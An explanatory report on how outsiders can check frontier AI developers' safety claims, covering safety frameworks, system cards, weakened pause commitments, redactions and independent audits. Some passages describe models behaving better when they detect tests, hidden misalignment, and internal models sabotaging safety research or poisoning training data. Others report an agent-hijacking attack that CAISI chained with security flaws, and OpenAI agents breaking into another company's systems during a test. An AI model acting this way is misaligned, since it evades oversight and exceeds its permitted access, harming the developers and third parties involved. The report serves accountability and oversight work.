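# How citizens and legislatures can scrutinise the safety claims of frontier AI developers

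## What is a lab safety claim, and who can check it?

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. They test their models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards and publish statements about the results, for instance that a new model could not help anyone design a novel biological weapon. A safety claim is any statement by a developer that a model, a safeguard or the company's conduct meets some standard of safety.

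Outsiders have little to go on besides the developers' own claims. Details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted, and the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that users, insurers, investors and lawmakers carry much of the risk but can do little to examine or contest it. Whether a given claim is true is a separate question from who may decide how much risk is acceptable, though people often confuse the two.

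### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, also has sections on periodic risk reports, external review and governance. Because Anthropic writes the policy and can change it, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 rested on trust.

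A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results and risk judgements. A safety case is more demanding, as it must give a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Few published documents fully meet that definition, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, comes close in its treatment of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues ends its makers did not intend. Anthropic sets out the argument as eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. Its staff had written a similar argument a year earlier. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from the company's models of that summer at "very low, but not fully negligible", and released the argument with an internal review and one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

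### Five kinds of claim

One clear demonstration refutes the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but nothing fully proves it, because a failed test may only mean that the testers gave up too early. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort that testers make to draw out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools or extra training. The strongest evidence for the claim is a long run of failures by skilled, well-equipped people who were trying hard to elicit the ability. Tests can also become less informative as models improve. In August 2026 Anthropic had less confidence than before in its assessment of an unreleased system, Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

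A claim that a safeguard works needs evidence that capable people tried to get round it and failed. It also needs operating records confirming that the safeguard was running everywhere it should have been, the whole time. These records matter because a developer can miss a lapse, as Anthropic did with an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests), which it disclosed in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, links the disclosure to a retroactive worsening of the company's rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

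Another safety claim is that a model behaves as intended. The evidence comes from how it behaves in staged tests, in ordinary use and in accidents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit across thousands of simulated scenarios and acknowledges that the company's testing still has limits. One limit is that a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that such recognition is more common than the company believes. Accidents avoid this problem, but the evidence they provide comes too late to prevent the first harm.

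The claim that a company followed its own framework is the one most like the claims accountants check. Dated test results, records of who approved a release and interviews with staff would mostly settle it, and much of that work requires no knowledge of machine learning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists whistleblower programmes and interviews among the few methods that can verify many kinds of claim, including claims about development practices. The paper is about treaties between states, but the point applies here too. The check is less useful when the framework is vaguely worded, because a company can then comply without doing very much.

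The last kind of claim is that the remaining risk is acceptable. Evidence can help settle how large the risk is, but not whether people should accept it. Suppose every expert agreed that releasing a certain model carried a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 0.0001 × 10,000, or one death a year, which is less than many ordinary products cause. Two people who agree on these figures could still disagree about the release. One might accept the risk for the sake of faster medical research, while the other might reject it because the deaths would come all at once, or because the people who might die never agreed to the risk and get none of the profit.

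The choice of baseline raises the same difficulty. A developer can count the whole risk its model poses, or only what the model adds to the risk from rivals' products. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to be candid about the whole risk even when the model adds little to it. Testing the model can't help answer the moral question of how far a danger is excused because someone else would have created it anyway.

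### Who can look, and what they can do

An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests models or examines safety practices. Some are private, like METR, and others are government bodies, like the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). An evaluator conducts an audit when it uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Some people with an interest in a safety claim can see much more information than others.

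| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including unreleased models | Choose what to test, publish and release |
| Private evaluator | What its agreement with the developer allows | Test models, review arguments, publish within the agreed terms |
| Government institute | Models that developers share, and the state's own knowledge of weapons | Test models, advise ministers |
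| Legislature | The documents and witnesses it can obtain | Question executives, make law |
| Press | Published documents, leaks, interviews | Compare statements with events |
| Employees | Daily practice inside the company | Object internally, alert the authorities or the public |
| Citizens | Published documents and the products | Vote, complain, campaign |

Developers set many of these terms. METR, for example, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could post its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

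### Five steps from claim to consequence

Five things must happen before anyone can hold a developer to a safety claim. The developer must disclose the claim and the grounds for it. Someone with access must verify it, and someone must explain the finding to people without technical training. Someone with the standing to do so must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Finally, that judgement must have a consequence, such as a delayed release, a new safeguard or a fine.

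Each step depends on the ones before it. Brundage and colleagues point out that published information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. A legislator who judges a risk from that information is relying on the company's account of it. The earlier steps also depend on the later ones, because a well-verified finding only adds to the record if it changes no decision.

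A dispute in autumn 2026 over how much AI is speeding up AI development went through most of these stages. In September Anthropic said that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. METR's researchers had access to the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and to interviews with staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. The underlying benchmark figure was growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up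 its own development?*

Verification took place, but the public has to take METR's word for it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, as Infobae reports, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details would show competitors how to go faster, which may well be right.

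Specialists could interpret the evidence differently. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's framework and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". One could also argue that it had not. Four-fifths of a doubling puts AI's own contribution at about 1.8 times, slightly below the figure in Anthropic's September statement, and the range of uncertainty extends well above and below it. METR's estimate also runs to October and includes newer models, so it does not prove the earlier statement false.

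Even if everyone agreed that Anthropic had crossed the line, Anthropic would decide what follows under the framework. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its policy. Unless some law applies, outsiders can investigate for eleven weeks without getting to decide anything.

### A worked example: Claude Opus 5.5

The September statement comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model on September 22. The same summary contains three other judgements that a lay reader would probably care about more. Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but does not treat it as having "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. It also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

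The factual part of the CB-1 judgement is how much the model helps someone trying to make a known weapon. The evaluative part is how much help is too much, and whether the safeguards Anthropic added are enough to justify release. Nobody can test the factual part through the public product, because anyone who typed in dangerous questions would mostly be testing the filter. The test requires a version without safeguards and testers who know weapons, so it would suit a government institute or a specialist evaluator under contract. A company has little obvious reason to exaggerate this danger, so outside effort is probably better spent checking the safeguards.

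The CB-2 judgement needs more scrutiny because it is the reassuring one. Anthropic bases it on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and did not improve on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in it. Those weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce human experts. An outsider would therefore have to check both the new test results and the earlier verdict in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. The scores are facts, but deciding which weaknesses disqualify a model, and how close to a human expert is too close, involves choosing where to set the threshold and how much doubt to tolerate when a mistake could be catastrophic. Anthropic had itself updated the threshold for novel weapons by August. An evaluator can report that change but has no special authority to approve it.

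The misalignment rating refers back to the August risk report, which came out before Opus 5.5. To check the rating, a critic has to ask whether the report's argument holds and whether it also applies to the newer model. The report's numbered claims make it easier to see which ones the argument depends on most. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent catastrophe from a hidden, severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour generally, so much of the reassurance has to come from a separate claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Evidence about training, monitoring and past behaviour bears on that claim. However, the sentence in the card attaches no number to the word "low". In August Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported. An outside check is feasible, since METR (2026)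 reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The August report also includes a review by Claude, but that is no substitute for an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

Anthropic's launch post names METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, as pre-release testers. The card's summary mentions external testing only for AI research and development, where it agreed with the company. In its summary of the work, METR (2026) describes five tasks and ten business days of access, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and it did not assess alignment. For METR's part, then, "tested by external evaluators" does not cover the weapons or misalignment judgements. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and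 adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges current evaluations cannot find every potential failure before deployment.

### Experts, or the people at risk?

People have long disagreed about who should make the evaluative judgements in governing technology. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) sets out both sides.

The case for experts draws on the physicist Étienne Klein. Scientific truth comes from testing rather than agreement, so giving every voice equal weight is the wrong way to find it. People outside a science tend to mistake its normal uncertainty and disagreement for ignorance. They also hear exaggerated threats and promises about AI, and populist pressure can turn either into policy. Experts can also act fast. Ter-Minassian's example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiological expertise took precedence over public opinion on lockdowns.

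On the other hand, AI is now used in medicine, work and the courts, so nearly everyone has a stake in it, including people who never chose to use it. Decisions made without them lack legitimacy and may meet resistance. Specialists also have blind spots. Those who governed the early internet, for example, failed to anticipate problems with misinformation and privacy. Public participation can also reduce the influence of those who profit most from the technology.

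Klein's argument for relying on experts is strong on whether a claim is true, since a vote cannot establish what Opus 5.5 is able to do. It is much weaker on whether a risk is acceptable. The pandemic example somewhat undermines it, because epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent but had no special knowledge of how much schooling or liberty was worth giving up to prevent them. In practice, leaving the judgement to experts has also often meant leaving it to the developer's own staff, which an argument for expertise does not justify.

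Democratic scrutiny also has limits. People who bear a risk have a claim to be heard about it, but bearing it does not make them able to estimate it. Many of those who bear the risks of a frontier model live in countries whose parliaments have no authority over the developer. Anthropic published the system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, too quickly for any legislature to deliberate on each. A legislature could instead decide in advance how much risk it will tolerate and what proof it expects, and leave experts to apply that standard to each new model.

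## What can an outsider learn from the documents that labs publish?

An outsider can learn a fair amount by comparing a developer's published documents. For example, a patient reader can check whether a system card covers the tests that the framework calls for, or whether this year's promise is weaker than last year's.

The documents that labs publish are good evidence of what a company has promised, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous its models are. An outsider cannot tell from them whether the company did what it wrote down, how hard its testers tried, or which results it left out.

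### What the frameworks promise

By late 2025 twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, most of them after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who inside the company is responsible. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

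The researchers accept that the low marks may partly reflect an unreasonable standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. However, they also calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from other industries without waiting for new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

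The scores measure whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A company that works carefully but lists few commitments in its document would score badly.

Many of the commitments are also hard to hold the companies to. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as large as pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Readers can't use such wording to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it kept its word.

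All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. For example, "less than a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand people" is a risk tolerance, but a promise to avoid "severe" risk is not. The study's executive summary mentions no company that asked the public what level of risk would be acceptable. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards. Leaving the limit unstated makes it hard for the company to consult the public about it and for outsiders to challenge it.

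A later review suggests the promises have weakened. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company more than a C+ in its July 2026 safety index. Its evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

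### Measuring silent revision

When a company revises its framework, it usually publishes some account of what changed. A silent revision is a material change that this account does not identify. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how common such changes are.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks, 43 files in total, along with each company's changelogs, marked-up copies and announcements. Seven companies had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and tracked 710 commitments across them, recording whether each was unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document or new. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what happens as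 a result.

Zhu then labelled each material change based on the company's own account. A change was "announced" if someone reading only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account pointed to the commitment or its class without giving the direction or substance, and "silent" if the account did neither. For example, Google DeepMind once had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version replaced the number with "historical rates". DeepMind's announcement described its threshold definitions as "sharpened", so Zhu counted the change as partially announced.

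The silent revision rate has a strict form and a lenient form:

Strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes ten material changes to its framework. In its announcement, it clearly describes four of them, such as testing for hacking ability every six months instead of every three. It also says it "revised the security requirements in section 4", which covers three more changes, but doesn't say whether they made the requirements stronger or weaker. It omits the last three, one of which drops a promise to let a government institute test models before release. The strict rate, which counts both the vague and the omitted changes, is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60%. The lenient rate, which counts only the omitted changes, is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

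The real figures are close to these. Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 69%, and the lenient rate was 30%. The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions, so they have no rate.

Longer accounts were not much better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its framework was more than 14,000 words long, yet 58 of the 86 material changes counted as silent under the strict measure. Accounts with more separate items tended to do better, though eight pairs are too few to be sure. The most reliable format was the redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, which the 64% figure leaves out. Zhu traced one of these in full and found that the redline marked all five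 material changes, while two of them counted as silent under the strict measure in the prose published with it. But a redline does not show which edits matter. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, which existing legal duties to explain revisions do not require.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) were weakenings, a category that includes removing or relocating a commitment. It also includes changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, and without these the share falls to 70%. Both percentages exclude 173 new commitments. When those are counted, the 230 weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes.

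Companies were also less open about weakenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned the affected area about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but were less likely to make clear that a promise had weakened. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

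The study's only author, Zhu, wrote the coding rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and the reliability checks all used Claude models. No other human coded independently. The models agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether a company had announced it fully or only partially. On that second question, agreement for the two models used as second coders was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate is especially sensitive to such judgements, and it fell from 53% to 30% as Zhu reviewed disputed cases. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is safer to quote.

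There is also a conflict of interest, because Anthropic makes Claude and Anthropic's revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Anthropic's two strict rates, 56% and 67%, are near the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Zhu has released the documents and the coding, so a sceptical reader could recode a sample by hand. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high.

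### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and its best-known promise was to stop if its safeguards fell behind. The policy matched levels of capability with levels of required protection, called AI Safety Levels. Zhu's appendix sets the successive wordings side by side, and they amount to the following:

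| Version | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures |
| 2.0, October 2024 | To act promptly to bring interim risk down to an acceptable level if it could not put the required safeguards in place at once |
| 2.2, May 2025 | To pause training if a model under development reached the capabilities that require stronger security, until that security was ready |
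| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay development and deployment as needed if it was clearly ahead of its competitors, for as long as it believed its lead was significant |

Version 2.0 had already weakened the general promise. If Anthropic could not meet its own standard, it could "act promptly" without stopping anything, and the chief executive and another officer could approve substitute measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision, but anyone who compared version 2.0 with its predecessor could have noticed it sixteen months before version 3.0. Version 2.0 still firmly required a pause in the narrower case of a model in training that needed stronger security.

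Anthropic was much more open about the change in version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked, improving the rest and adding measures for transparency and accountability. It described the new unilateral commitments as more realistic. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful company stops and a careless one carries on, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses influence over what happens next.

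Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thought people had wrongly come to see the policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast". A LessWrong commenter on the post was not persuaded, and quoted an earlier piece on such commitments that included the idea of delaying development "if needed". The commenter thought it would be odd if that had secretly meant "unless others carry on".

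Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance, but thinks it still broke promises that people had relied on. He argues that this makes it harder to trust Anthropic in future, and harder for companies and governments to coordinate.

Karnofsky is right that the policy was always open to revision, but his defence weakens the case for relying on any voluntary framework. The promise to pause mattered most in a close race, which is also when a company has most reason to revise it, because stopping would be expensive. People who took the promise as a firm limit were perhaps naive, but Anthropic benefited from their belief.

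A company can also be more cautious than its policy requires. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no specific incident had prompted the decision. He considered a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds without matching safeguards. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The delay is evidence that Anthropic was willing on this occasion, but an outsider reading the company's policy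 could not have counted on it.

### What the documents leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. In the third edition, from December 2025, the average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found companies most secretive about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

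The fall in scores is partly due to changes in how they were measured. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators, raised the bar for several of them and scored four companies for the first time. The researchers also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. However, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. A high score is not evidence of safety, since many indicators concern matters such as data sources and energy.

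The index's findings on testing are more relevant to safety claims. Companies usually published evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. Separately, people also misread results that companies report properly.

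Withheld results are harder to detect. If a framework promises a test and the system card doesn't report it, a reader can spot the omission. A reader can also compare successive cards and ask why a test in one is missing from the next, although the reason may be innocent, such as the test having become too easy. But if a company runs an extra test, dislikes the result and never mentions it, a reader can't learn about it from the public documents.

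Labs can also withdraw or alter documents after publishing them. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main policy, so readers could not check the framework's list of changes against the earlier texts. In 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with an altered file that had the same version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones, but the replacement left out those that would only match them.

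### Models used only inside the company

System cards usually accompany public releases, so a model used only inside the company may not have one. Such a model can still be dangerous, because developers use their best systems to write code, generate training data and evaluate other models. A misaligned model could interfere with safety research, plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the data used to train its successor.

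Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of disclosures about the models that companies use for this kind of work, including models that are also on public sale. They would give priority to four of them:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in relevant areas
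- which safeguards apply to internal use
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Under one proposal, companies would report at least every 90 days, and sooner if internal use changes significantly. Companies already publish some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours for alignment testing before making Claude Mythos Preview widely available to its staff.

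The proportion of changes that a human reviews is probably the most informative of the four for a non-specialist. If it fell from 90% to 20% in a year, a reader could tell without understanding the code that the company was relying much more on its models. The figure could still mislead, because a hurried reviewer may approve whatever the model writes, which is presumably why the proposal also covers the method of review.

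Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could not easily verify these reports without access to the models, but they think companies would have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That seems a little optimistic, since the record only deters a company that expects someone to check it against the facts.

### Which redactions are defensible?

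A company is justified in keeping some things secret, such as dangerous weapons instructions that its testers obtained from a model, or exactly how its filters recognise a forbidden request. But security rarely justifies hiding the outcome of a test. A company can report how many people tried to get round a filter, how long they had and whether they succeeded, without describing any method that worked. Charnock and colleagues also distinguish between training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which generally reveal no specific weakness, and the details of monitoring systems, which might. A company that redacts these training methods on security grounds should therefore explain its reasons more fully.

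Trade secrets are a more difficult case. News of a large training run, or of how a company divides its computing power, could help competitors. The researchers suggest publishing such facts after a delay or replacing exact amounts with summary measures, either of which would protect most of the commercial value. But sometimes the secret is also the evidence for a safety claim, as in METR's review of Anthropic's pace of development. In such cases, someone outside the company should at a minimum read the redacted passages and state publicly whether they support the published text.

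A company should not redact a public safety document to avoid embarrassment, since embarrassing results are often the ones readers most need. Charnock and colleagues note that outside reviewers can agree to keep their findings confidential, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. That may be worthwhile if it gets a fault fixed, but the company should not then cite the confidential review to reassure the public.

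A document should show where every redaction is, roughly how much is missing and why. If a company deletes a passage without marking the gap, readers cannot know there was anything to ask about. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has a section on redactions in risk reports.

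## What do independent evaluators add, and how independent are they?

Independent evaluators can fill some of the gaps in a company's documents because they run their own tests and sometimes read unpublished records or question staff. They also find faults that the company has missed. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US government counterpart, looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI found two new security flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the AI agent itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

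How much an evaluator finds depends on the terms of the work, and the developer usually has the most say over those.

### How an outside evaluation works

The developer normally decides whether an evaluation happens and who carries it out. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law in autumn 2026 required a developer to bring in outside evaluators, although the EU's AI Act recommends it.

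The evaluator and developer then agree on access. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators at the end of 2025 could only send questions to a model through the same interface as ordinary customers. That mostly tests the filters, so evaluators who want to measure the model's own abilities need a version with the filters switched off. To check whether the company followed its own rules, they need internal documents and conversations with staff, which developers grant much less often.

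Evaluators usually have little time to test a model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to assess OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days, but it narrowed the scope of its work and ended up with only four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. If evaluators fail to elicit a dangerous ability in four days, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

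The developer often sees an evaluator's findings before anyone else. Brundage and colleagues think a company should have the chance to correct factual errors, but some companies have had much more control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The developer decides whether to release the model. No evaluator described here can block a release, including AISI, which works with developers by voluntary agreement. An evaluator can warn the company before release or the public afterwards, but someone else has to act on the warning.

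### The main evaluators

The table compares six evaluators as they stood in late 2026. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Apollo Research studies whether models might secretly work against the people who control them.

| Evaluator | Status and funding | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government body | Unreleased models, some with safeguards off | Publishes its own findings |
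| CAISI | US government body | Early access to some products | Has published jointly with AISI |
| METR | Nonprofit that takes no fees from AI companies | Close to an employee's at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research | Private research organisation | Agreed models, records and staff at OpenAI | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact evidence |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | One chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
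| Faculty | Commercial firm that Anthropic pays | Limited so far | Limited so far |

Governments pay for AISI and CAISI, so neither needs a developer's money, and both can draw on government expertise in weapons and hacking. But they depend on developers for early access, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may be reluctant to criticise them. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with AI development, and would leave most auditing to private bodies, with governments setting the standards, accrediting the auditors and punishing negligent ones.

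### What an audit could establish

An evaluator who tests one model learns fairly little about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways a correct finding can mislead. An auditor may examine the public model while staff use a riskier one internally, or the company may loosen a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still do harm once someone connects it to other software. A company can also protect its public product well but leave the model itself easy to steal.

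They therefore want audits of whole companies, and propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence readers can place in each audit. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor gets | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to elicit, anything the company conceals |
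| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some view of the model's inner workings, plus test logs, decision records and interviews | Careless practice, cherry-picked results | Problems in areas it did not sample, secret training runs |
| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
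| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Suppose a company says that it tested its new model thoroughly, found no ability to carry out novel cyberattacks and followed its usual rules for release. At level 1, an auditor could run its own tests for three weeks and report the same result, but it would mostly have to take the company's word for the rest. At level 2, it could also repeat some of the company's tests, check that the published results were typical and read the record of who approved the release. It would need level 3 to say with much confidence that the company had no second, more dangerous model that it hadn't disclosed. Level 4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company will cheat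 if it can, such as when verifying an agreement between the US and China.

In January 2026 the researchers considered level 1 achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 still need new technology, such as reliable ways to account for all of a company's computing power, and the researchers thought neither was likely before 2027. Money is a smaller obstacle. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or about $200 million a year. Even the most demanding audit would cost only a few per cent of that annual sum.

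Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other bodies that might gain work from such a system, so they have a stake in the proposal. But the paper openly acknowledges how much the cheaper audits would miss.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

An embedded evaluator is an outsider with continuing access to a developer's systems, similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them using the example of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an internal test. Tests of the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

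In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" too. At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

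In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

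Anthropic then moved some way towards its pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR says about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted material. This is a clear improvement on METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic could edit.

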